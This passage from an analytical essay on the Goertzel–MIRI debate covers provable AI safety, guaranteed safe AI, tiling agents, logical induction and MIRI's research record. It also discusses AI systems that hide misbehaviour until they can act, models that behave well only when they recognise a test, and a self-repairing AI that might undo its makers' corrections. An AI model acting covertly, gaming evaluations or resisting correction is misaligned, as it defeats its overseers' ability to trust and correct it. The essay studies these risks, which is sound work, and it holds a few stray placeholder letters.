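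Whether people get a warning therefore depends on which ability appears first. If an AI can do serious harm before it can reliably hide, people will probably get one. If it can hide first, slower progress gives people more time, but the systems they see during that time will all seem well behaved. At the speeds in the table, seven doublings between X and Y would mean twenty months to three and a half years of false reassurance.

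Deceptive AIs might still reveal themselves. An AI that expects its makers to replace it with a stronger one may act early, even with only a 10 per cent chance of success. AIs from different generations or companies may also have different goals, which would give an AI little reason to wait for another to take over. The participant who described X and Y assumed that deceptive AIs would be fairly well allied with one another. Barak thought it unlikely that one generation would identify with its successors in this way, though he agreed that people need to study the possibility.

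Researchers have caught current AIs cheating, deceiving people and sabotaging work, and have learned from it. This supports Barak's prediction that failures appear early, but it can't show that failures will stay visible once AIs become better at hiding them.

### Systems that recognise a test

An AI that recognises a test can behave differently in it, even without a secret plan. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, worked with OpenAI on this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers looked for "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting important information. They trained OpenAI's models to read and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in the model o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

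That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement in both models, but the researchers could not rule out that part of it came from better recognition of tests. The models' written reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested, and these remarks became more frequent after the training. The researchers also found evidence that recognising a test affected behaviour, because the models acted covertly less often when their reasoning identified a test than when it did not.

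A low score could understate how often a model acts covertly. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model recognises four out of five tests and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly in 2 per cent of the cases it classifies as real. Its measured rate would be one-fifth of 2 per cent, or 0.4 per cent. In ordinary use, if it never classified a real case as a test, the rate would be 2 per cent, five times as high.

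This also complicates the demand by one of Barak's critics that AI developers bring present failures close to zero before they build anything stronger. The critic argued that methods that don't fully work in easy cases are unlikely to work in hard ones. Another participant warned against trying to drive a number to zero, because any fall in the number then looks like progress. If models learn to recognise tests, repeated training against the same tests can improve their scores more than their behaviour.

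For now, researchers can partly check for this because the models write down much of their reasoning, including any suspicion that they are being tested. A model that recognised a test without writing anything about it would be much harder to detect. Testing whether an intelligent system would attempt a takeover is harder still, because researchers have to convince it that it has an opportunity to do so without ever giving it one.

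## Can an AGI be proved safe before it is built?

A test shows only how a system behaves in the situations tested, while a mathematical proof covers every situation that its assumptions allow, including ones nobody thought of. If researchers could prove an AGI safe before building it, they would depend much less on lessons from early systems. Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce such a proof for an AGI that would run on a real computer.

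### What would a proof establish?

A proof of safety is a theorem about a design. It shows that any system built to that design will meet an exact specification of what counts as safe, provided that certain assumptions about the hardware and the world are true.

Suppose a controller heats a tank of water that must never go above 83 degrees. It reads a thermometer once a second and switches the heater off if the reading is 80 or more. Assume that the water starts cold, that the thermometer is accurate to within half a degree, and that only the heater warms the water, by at most 2 degrees a second and only while it is on. Whenever the heater is on, the last reading was below 80, so the water was then below 80.5 degrees and will still be below 82.5 at the next reading. The water can therefore never reach 83.

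This covers every possible sequence of readings, which no amount of testing could do. The engineers can stop worrying about the controller's logic, but they now have to trust A and S instead of D. The thermometer might come loose, a fire might start beside the tank, or 83 degrees might be the wrong limit because a seal melts at 75.

Goertzel suggested a similar reading of "provably" in 2010. On his reading, an AGI would be provably safe if its safety followed from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party found reasonable. He then asked who this party would be, and whether it meant most scientists or the Institute itself.

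Cryptographers have long used proofs of this kind, and MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), a post by Muehlhauser, describes how some of them failed. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that attackers could break his encryption system only if they could factor a very large number, which is assumed but not proved to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that attackers could break it much more easily if they tricked a user into decrypting a chosen message. Attackers have also worked out secrets from the electricity a computer uses, which such proofs usually leave out. In 2009 researchers easily broke a "provably secure" signature scheme because its four-page proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

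All this happened in a field where "secure" has a fairly precise meaning. "Friendly" has no such meaning yet.

### Goertzel's four objections

Goertzel first objected that a mathematical computer does not exist in the real world. A physical computer obeys physical laws, which people have repeatedly had to revise, and he argued that the next revision might make a proof irrelevant. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting to eat humanity once it reaches an IQ of 333.

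Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that physics can be unfinished and still be completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity seems to make no difference to present AI systems. A specification could also require the AI to stay within the conditions where the known laws hold. This is a good reply, since Newton's laws remained accurate enough for designing bridges after Einstein showed they were inexact. The risk of being eaten by aliens would be just as great for a civilisation that had raised its AGIs in the way Goertzel recommends.

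Missing facts about the world are a more serious problem than missing laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on the details of human cells. People have to learn those details by observation, and a proof that depends on them is no more reliable than the observations.

Goertzel also thought that nobody knew how to state the goal. He wrote that even if researchers proved an architecture would always achieve a goal G, they might be unable to turn the everyday idea of safety into a precise G. Goertzel and Pitt noted that moral philosophers had long struggled to formalise human morality. MIRI held nearly the same view. It considered friendliness much harder to specify than security, because friendliness involves a lot of philosophy and humans are notoriously bad at philosophy.

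Some safety requirements are harder to specify than others. Engineers routinely specify that a robot must not collide with anything. It is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what harm is. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

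A related objection is that people mostly do not know their values as definitions. They learn them through practice, empathy and remembered experience, so Goertzel thought an AGI would learn them best by dealing with people. It is hard to guarantee what an AGI would learn this way. One possible answer is to include learned concepts in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications written in logic that use neural networks to represent human concepts. Engineers could train a network to recognise harm, then prove that the AI never does anything the network classifies as harmful.

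The proof would then be only as reliable as the network. A network trained on familiar kinds of harm may fail to recognise a new kind, and an AI that searches hard for permitted actions is likely to find harmful ones that the network permits by mistake. Goertzel's objection therefore still holds, but his own AGIs would face the same danger, because they too might learn something slightly different from what their teachers meant.

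Finally, Goertzel strongly suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would have to be partly unpredictable. He based this on neuroscience and on his own practical design and theoretical work. He may well be right, but people can prove things about systems they can't predict. For example, a programmer can prove that a strong chess program will always make a legal move, even though nobody can predict which one. The Institute (now MIRI) had something similar in mind when it suggested that only the top control layer of an early AGI might need to be simple enough for proofs.

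Unpredictability is a bigger obstacle to a proof when the property to be proved is hard to check. A chess program can instantly check a move against the rules. A control layer could check that a new medicine or a political speech will not harm humanity only if it understood the consequences about as well as the system it controls does.

### Two ways to define what people want

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The designers would specify a process for working this out, instead of a list of human values, and the AI would follow it.

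Goertzel and Pitt explained Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) with the example of Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be non-violent. CEV would leave killing Martians out of Bob's contribution because the person he wants to be would not want it. But people have conflicting aspirations, some lasting for years and some for minutes, and CEV needs a rule for deciding between them.

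Goertzel called CEV a great science-fiction notion and "incredibly infeasible". In March 2010 he offered a simpler variant, coherent aggregated volition (CAV), in which an AI would look for a compact, consistent set of values close to those people actually hold. CAV would also drop "killing Martians", but for a different reason. Whatever Bob aspires to, the wish is presumably rare and fits badly with the rest of human values.

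The two proposals can lead to different results when a bad value is common. Suppose that nine people in ten approve of slavery, and that most of them would change their minds if they understood what slaves go through. CEV would reject slavery, but CAV might keep it, because slavery is popular and can be part of a consistent set of values. CAV is easier to compute because it starts from what people want now, but for the same reason it may preserve their mistakes.

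Goertzel later renamed his proposal coherent blended volition because readers kept mistaking it for an average. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to blend the essential elements of different views into a harmonious whole, and each party would have to agree that the result included enough of its own view. This process is closer to a negotiation than a formula. It may be a good way to choose values, but nobody can state its result in a theorem before it has taken place.

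Goertzel also became more favorable to Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he wrote that if AGIs worked towards a consistent set of values in close collaboration with diverse human communities, the process would approximate CEV fairly well. He admitted that the concepts were too imprecise to give much practical guidance.

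### GOLEM

Goertzel had his own candidate for a provably safe AGI, called GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), a framework that designers could wrap around another AI system, such as OpenCog. In 2010 he claimed that it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014), a later journal paper on the design, presents an "informal but careful argument" that the system might keep its original goals while becoming radically more intelligent.

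Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, lists the components. The system stores a history of its actions, its internal states and its surroundings, and improves itself in four steps:

1. A Searcher looks for a program that might run the system better than the present one.
2. A Predictor estimates how likely each possible future would be if that program were in charge.
3. A Goal Evaluator scores each future by how well it fulfils the system's goal.
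4. A Metaprogram installs the program with the best prospects.

Another component, the Tester, checks how well each proposed Predictor would have predicted the system's own past. The Metaprogram can also use the Searcher to find better Predictors and Searchers, so one improvement can help produce the next.

One simple way to rate a program is to multiply the score of each future it could lead to by that future's probability, then add up the results. Suppose a cautious program has a 0.9 chance of leading to a future worth 10 points and a 0.1 chance of one worth 0, for a total of 9. A cleverer program has a 0.6 chance of a future worth 20 and a 0.4 chance of one worth minus 50, for a total of minus 8, so GOLEM would install the cautious program.

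GOLEM's goals might persist because it evaluates each change by its present goal, like Muehlhauser's machine with the goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Metaprogram would therefore reject a program that would pursue something else. In the "fixed" version of GOLEM, the Goal Evaluator, Tester and Metaprogram can never change.

Goertzel considered GOLEM "horribly computationally inefficient", and a rough calculation suggests why. There are about 10^30 possible programs that are just 100 binary digits long, about the length of a twelve-letter word. A computer that tested a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, and GOLEM must also predict and score many possible futures for each one. Useful programs are much longer. A practical Searcher would have to skip nearly all possible programs and use rough predictions, so any guarantee would have to allow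 for the Searcher's errors. In his published 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said it was unclear whether anyone would ever be able to build GOLEM.

Unlimited computing power would not solve the other problems. The Goal Evaluator has to score whole futures, so someone must first define what makes a future good. The Tester rates Predictors by their record, and a rapidly improving AI will keep creating situations unlike any in that record.

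Goertzel had thought the fixed version of GOLEM more suitable for rigorous proofs, but his later work also counts against it. In his 2024 paper, he argued that a system with some unchangeable parts and some highly adaptable ones will often find ways to work around the unchangeable parts, and might persuade or bribe somebody to alter them. An "adaptive" GOLEM, which can change every component, avoids this objection, but much less can be proved about it. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) quotes Goertzel's suspicion, offered only as intuition, that such systems would tend to become compassionate instead of megalomaniac.

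The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed an even stricter design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), practical systems based on language models replace these intractable proofs with tests. So far, then, builders have found, as Goertzel did, that they can get self-improvement now if they give up the proof.

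### Did the Institute ever demand certainty?

Muehlhauser wrote in a 2013 post that MIRI had concluded no AGI could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely sure that a specification captures everything people care about or that a proof contains no mistakes. A proof would only give people more confidence than they could otherwise have. He added that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase, and that he could not find Yudkowsky using it.

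Goertzel hadn't invented the demand for proof, as a reader later showed by sending him several passages that came close to it. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI". He had also said that the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI was to build a mind whose changes to itself were provably correct, or at least provably not catastrophic. The Institute's 2009 review also mentioned "provably human-friendly" AI.

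In the post, MIRI summed up its message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely would not. The Institute therefore thought a proof was necessary but would not make success certain. Goertzel objects to this view.

Yudkowsky gave his reason in a reply to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, an essay Sotala co-wrote. The essay suggested that a 10 per cent chance of complete safety was worse than a 40 per cent chance of a method that was 40 per cent safe. Multiplying the figures gives 0.1 for the first option and 0.16 for the second. The essay also warned that less careful builders would probably finish first, so somebody should work on imperfect safety measures for imperfect AGIs.

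Yudkowsky answered that the 40 per cent was an illusion. He said Friendly AI was not about "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". An AI that improves itself might make a billion changes to its own code, and if each has a small independent chance of corrupting the goals, the total risk becomes enormous. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one corruption in n changes is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

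| Chance that one change corrupts the goals | Chance of at least one corruption in a billion changes |
|---|---|
| One in a million | Practically certain |
| One in a billion | 63 per cent |
| One in a trillion | 0.1 per cent |

No ordinary test could show that a failure happens less than once in a trillion times. Yudkowsky thought a proof could, because a computer chip is a highly predictable environment. In a 2005 message that MIRI reproduced, he wrote that if the underlying logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the extra steps add no new risk.

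This use of proof is much narrower than the one Goertzel attacked. It requires assumptions about a chip rather than the whole world, and it has to show only that the rewritten program keeps the old goals, so his objections about physics and about defining friendliness have less force. But the proof also achieves less, because it would preserve a bad goal as reliably as a good one. It also depends on an AI being able to trust a proof about its own successor, a problem that later took up much of the Institute's mathematical research.

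Goertzel had been thinking about the same danger, and in August 2008 he announced a paper on "goal drift" under repeated self-modification. Goertzel (2008) warned readers that despite its equations he had not proved anything. His 2024 paper, which only sketches its proofs, uses a theorem about contractions, which are processes that bring a system closer to a fixed point each time they run. He expected this approach to bias AGIs strongly towards their creators' guidelines, but not to give "the absolute guarantees some might seek".

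Goertzel (2026) developed the idea further with the help of AI agents. *Goals That Grow Back* describes a mind whose goals are spread through its memories and habits, so that it can rebuild a damaged goal. Suppose that in each round, repair first halves the system's distance from its goals, and then new changes add one unit. After a billion rounds, the distance would still be no more than two units, whereas without repair it would be a billion.

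Goertzel has found a real gap in Yudkowsky's argument, which does not allow for this kind of repair. Small errors need not accumulate if something keeps correcting them, but this works only while each error is small enough to repair. If one change in a million destroys the repair process itself, the table above applies again. Goertzel accepts that a single oversized change could wreck such a system, so he adds a checkpoint that examines each change before the system makes it. That checkpoint needs to be extremely reliable. Goertzel also had not yet run the experiments. And a mind that restores its goals after damage might also undo a correction by makers who had found those goals to be wrong.

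By 2022 Yudkowsky had largely stopped demanding proof. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he was not asking for provable alignment and would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He still thought nobody knew how to build one. Goertzel therefore cannot rebut this position by arguing that safety is unprovable. He would have to show that his own methods offer better than even odds of avoiding that many deaths.

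### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers took up the idea of proof with more enthusiasm. Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AIs would seek resources and protect themselves, was among the first. A page on his Self-Aware Systems website, *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety and pointed to its successful use in safety-critical systems. Ten years later he and the physicist Max Tegmark wrote a manifesto, *Provably safe systems* (2023). They complained that many researchers seemed resigned to treating AGIs as black boxes. They hoped people could study the insides of a trained network, extract what it had learned, and rewrite this in a formal language that allows proofs. They also wanted to build safety into the machines and institutions around an AGI, since its computations can hurt people only when they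 lead to actions in the world.

Omohundro and Tegmark were also among the seventeen authors of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. Its lead author, David Dalrymple, worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues divide the task into three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
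- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, and produces a guarantee that others can audit.

The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a complete proof. As long as the verifier can check what the AI does, engineers can build it by any method, and no one has to understand it. This removes much of Goertzel's objection about unpredictability.

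Dalrymple and colleagues support their case with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. By contrast, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. But the history of bridges also supports Goertzel's position, because engineers improved their theory partly by studying collapsed bridges. They could do this because no single collapse killed everyone.

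The hardest part is the world model. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller, but not for the world economy. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps has at least a (1 − ε)^n chance of being safe in reality.

Yudkowsky's formula applies here too. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of error, the guarantee has about a 99 per cent chance of holding for 100 steps but only a 37 per cent chance for 10,000. A proof can stop small risks from building up inside the program, but they then build up in the assumptions about the world. An AGI meant to run for decades therefore needs a far more accurate model of the world than one that designs a single component and stops.

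Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work, and that such planning is possible only if a sufficiently accurate world model is possible too. But a model accurate enough to find one harmful plan that works is not necessarily accurate enough to rule out every harmful plan, as a verifier must. The model might also exist only inside the AI, in a form that people cannot check.

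Human behaviour is especially hard to model, because an accurate model of a person would itself be an AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could instead list a range of things people might do and require the AI to be safe whichever they choose. This is sensible for a self-driving car. For an AI that gives advice, a wide range would make nearly all advice count as unsafe, since somebody could misuse almost any useful fact. A narrow range would leave out that misuse.

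Proof therefore looks most promising for powerful AI with a limited job, such as controlling a machine or finding new medicines, where engineers can set a limit on how toxic the proposed molecules may be. It has little to offer yet for the AGIs Goertzel wants to build, which would live among people, learn from them and eventually redesign themselves. The best reply is that people could build the limited kind first. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that building a world model at least requires people to write them down. Goertzel's plan also relies on such a belief, that the effects of a good upbringing will last.

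### If machines write the proofs

Proving something about even a small program can take experts a lot of work. In his 2005 message, Yudkowsky hoped that proofs about an AI's rewrites would become manageable once the AI could reason at least as well as a human mathematician. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics, and Dalrymple and colleagues expected such progress to make verification substantially easier.

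A short, simple program can check each line of a proof written by an AI, so people do not have to trust the AI. The program will reject a false proof whether the AI made a mistake or was trying to deceive. This is unusual in AI safety, where people normally have to wonder whether a clever system is telling the truth. If the work of writing proofs were the main obstacle, better AI could remove it.

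But the checker cannot determine whether the theorem is the right one. If somebody types 830 degrees instead of 83 into the specification for the water tank, a controller that lets the water boil can pass with a valid proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider having an AI write the specification or the world model. People would then have to examine the AI's work themselves, because no program can check it against what people want. The more complicated it is, the more easily they could miss a mistake or a deliberate trick.

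AI might still help engineers improve specifications. They could ask it for the worst situation it can find that satisfies every rule, as Rivest found a hole in Rabin's definition of security. For the tank, it might describe a melted seal at 78 degrees, and the engineers would lower the limit. They could repeat this until it found nothing more that alarmed them. This would be much better than writing the rules only once, but it would rely on trial and correction, and on people recognising a bad outcome when they saw one.

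## What did the Institute's mathematical research achieve?

In 2010, Goertzel claimed that GOLEM came closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public. The Institute had published very little mathematics by then, and it began full-time technical research only in 2013. Its mathematicians then spent several years studying how an AI can trust the proofs that its next version will act on, the problem that Yudkowsky's argument for proof had left open.

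### Why an AI can't simply trust its own kind of proof

Suppose an AI called A controls a tank of water that must never boil, and is considering replacing itself with B, a faster and cleverer version. A can't list everything B will do, because an AI that could predict all of B's decisions would already be as clever as B. So A has to approve B based on what it knows in general about how B makes decisions.

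In the simplest design, A and B each take an action only after proving it safe in T, a formal theory (a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference). Most people would accept B as safe, because B acts only on proofs in T and whatever T proves is true. But A also reasons in T, and T cannot in general prove that whatever T proves is true.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list:

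If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

For any statement φ, T can therefore prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's discovery that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add the assumption that φ is false, the extended theory proves that T does not prove φ. It thereby proves its own consistency, since adding "φ is false" to T causes a contradiction only if T proves φ. By Gödel's result, the extended theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

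Now let φ be "boiling the tank is safe". A wants a guarantee that covers every action B might take, including this one. If A derives the guarantee from its trust in T, then T must prove "if T proves that boiling the tank is safe, then boiling the tank is safe". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that boiling the tank is safe. The same reasoning works for any other action, so A's rule would permit everything. A theory useful for safety therefore can't give A this guarantee. The Institute called this the Löbian obstacle.

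The obstacle applies only to proofs that A has not seen. If B presented a proof that some action was safe, A could check it and accept it. But A must decide whether to build B before B has found any proofs. B may be safe, but A cannot prove it this way.

### Ways round the obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) set out the problem and some partial remedies. An agent "tiles" if it will approve successors very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff did the original work, and workshops in November 2012 and April 2013 refined it.

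One remedy uses a chain of theories. The first, T0, is an ordinary theory of arithmetic. T1 is T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T3 can approve a successor that reasons in T2, because T3 includes the assumption that T2's theorems are true. That successor can approve one that uses T1, which can approve one that uses T0. The agent that uses T0 can't approve any successor on these grounds.

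The drawback is that every successor reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, even though self-improvement is meant to produce a better reasoner. The designers also have to choose the length of the chain in advance. They could start at level one billion to cover Yudkowsky's billion changes, and the weaker theories would probably still be strong enough for most practical questions about tanks. But no agent in the chain could approve an exact copy of itself, even if it wanted to run on two machines.

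Another remedy treats the number of levels left as an unknown, κ. When a successor proves a statement about κ, its parent accepts the same statement about κ − 1. Because κ has no fixed value, parent and successor can run the same program, and the chain never visibly gets shorter. But the parent still establishes only that slightly weaker versions of its successor's conclusions are true.

Designers could also avoid the problem by installing a proof checker that no version of the AI may alter. Each version would have to submit a proof before every action, and no version would need to trust proofs it had not seen. The designers would be the ones trusting T. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a November 2024 post about this research, preferred a similar design, with a "fixed meta level" above an AI that becomes very powerful. The commenter thought that this might make desirable properties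 easier to prove, and that the Löbian obstacle mattered mainly for an AI that improves itself to superintelligence. However, an AI with a fixed checker can never improve its basic standards of proof, and Goertzel's warning about adaptable systems that find ways around their unchangeable parts applies directly to it.

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. Suppose two programs can read each other's code and are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program cooperates if it can prove in T that the other will. If a proof of "both cooperate" exists, each program will find it and cooperate, so T proves "if T proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that both cooperate, so they do. Later work extended the result to programs with limited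 memory and speed. The result may matter for dealings between AIs, but it does not show how to make an AI friendly to people.

### The agent foundations agenda

The Institute placed this work in a larger programme called agent foundations. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divides the programme into three parts. The first, "highly reliable agent designs", covers how an AI should model the world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematics, and reason about successors more intelligent than itself. Reasoning about such successors, which includes tiling, is called "Vingean reflection", after Vernor Vinge. The second part covers designs that tolerate their makers' errors, and the third covers ways of specifying values.

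The agenda was therefore a plan to understand the components of a safe AI before anyone tried to assemble one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, later surveyed the problems that remained unsolved. Traditional theories of rational action treat an agent as something outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. The player can hold a complete model of the game and doesn't have to worry about the game altering their brain. A real AI is part of the world it acts on, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as a physical object. The survey, published six years after the Institute had turned to technical research, was informal and described obstacles more than solutions.

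### Betting on mathematics

The Institute's best-known theorem concerns uncertainty about mathematics. An AI with limited computing power can't work out every consequence of what it knows, so it needs sensible degrees of belief about statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide them, because it has a law that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In logic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies every true statement of arithmetic, including the one that gives the 87,653rd digit of π. A reasoner who obeyed the law would therefore have to be as sure of that digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating it.

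*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a solution based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so if it gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, anybody may buy or sell that share for 50 cents. A slow process of deduction keeps producing theorems, and the reasoner tries to set accurate prices long before the proofs arrive.

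Suppose the reasoner knows that a program outputs a single number, but prices "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" at 70 cents each. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.40. At most one statement is true, so the trader pays out at most $1 and keeps at least 40 cents. One such mistake does little damage, but if the reasoner makes it about program after program, the trader's winnings grow without limit.

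The logical induction criterion rules this out by requiring that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market. A strategy is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) says that a trader exploits a market if the possible value of the trader's holdings rises without limit over time but never falls without limit, so a trader who can win only by risking ever larger losses does not exploit it. The possible values are those that agree with what the deductive process has proved so far.

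Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy this criterion. Their algorithm pools all the efficient traders into one "trading firm" and limits how much each can lose. Every day the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the statements turn out. If the firm can gain at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, its total gain never exceeds $1.

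Many other good properties follow from this single criterion. The program's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit of infinite time. It recognises patterns in mathematics long before it could check each case, and learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent that a distant digit of π is 7, if no efficient method predicts such digits. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

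Its most relevant property for tiling is that it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, if it finds out that its later self will be 90 per cent sure of a statement, it becomes about 90 per cent sure of that statement now. A needed something close to this attitude towards B, but could not adopt it while insisting on certainty.

But the program only forms beliefs. It doesn't decide anything, even which questions to think about, so it isn't an agent that could approve a successor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index lists a June 2018 post called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

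Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and most of its guarantees hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long they take to hold. The criterion allows any finite loss, so a reasoner could lose a dollar a day to the same trader for a million days and still satisfy it. This is a reasonable simplification in a theory of reasoning, but it is a serious gap for safety because an AI that controls something dangerous has to be right early on.

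### What outside reviewers found

In 2016 the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy made an unusually thorough attempt to evaluate this research. It asked the Institute for five of its best recent results. Four dealt with uncertainty about mathematics, and one dealt with computer systems that reason about computations like their own. The reviewers included seven computer science professors, a graduate student, and four technical advisers, among them Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

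The advisers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" on the whole. They judged the five results together to be about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The exception was a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflection in HOL, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it.

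The advisers also had doubts about the choice of problems. They generally did not think that solving them would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI, and there was "a strong consensus" that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy considered giving the Institute $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. It justified the grant partly by its own uncertainty and partly by the Institute's early work drawing attention to the problem of giving AI the right values.

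This review is good evidence about the four papers it covered in writing, but weaker evidence about the Institute's best work. The 2013 tiling paper was not among the five pieces of work reviewed. Logical induction was, but only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, because the Institute had not yet written it up and asked for confidentiality. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. That could mean the others had missed something, but he had also worked with the Institute. Open Philanthropy tried to keep his joint work out of the sample for that reason. The Institute had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. This may have been true, but it also means the Institute expected its results to persuade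 hardly any readers who had not had long discussions with its staff.

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It repeated that Open Philanthropy had been unconvinced by the research approach in 2016, so the grant alone does not show that it had come to believe in agent foundations.

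### The Institute's own verdicts

By then the Institute was changing direction. In May 2016 it had announced a second agenda on machine learning, and in 2017 it began a new programme that it mostly kept private. It sought new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the method of training a neural network through many small adjustments. The Institute wanted AI whose thinking people could follow, in time for the first AGIs to be built that way.

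In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. They had lost hope partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Money was probably not the main constraint, since the Institute spent about $7.4 million that year, more than four times its spending in 2015.

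Soares was writing about the 2017 programme, though people sometimes quote his words as a verdict on all of the Institute's mathematics. The Institute continued its work on agent foundations, and the same update includes praise for two new results. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism" deals with a reasoner whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth. Because the 2017 programme was mostly private, outsiders can't check which of Soares's three explanations is right.

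In January 2024, MIRI gave a much broader verdict in a strategy statement by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. MIRI (2024) wrote that humanity's understanding of how to align smarter-than-human AI was "vastly lower than what's likely to be required", and included its own work in that judgement. It thought the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough. It had changed its strategy in 2023, and now expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated the announcement and described the new aim as an international halt to frontier AI development for "a very long time".

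Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the strategy statement, arguing that research was the Institute's greater strength in the medium to long term and should remain a substantial part of its work, with more experiments. By contrast, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had led the research, thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at all with their present mental abilities, and should first find ways to make humans more intelligent.

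### Tiling since 2024

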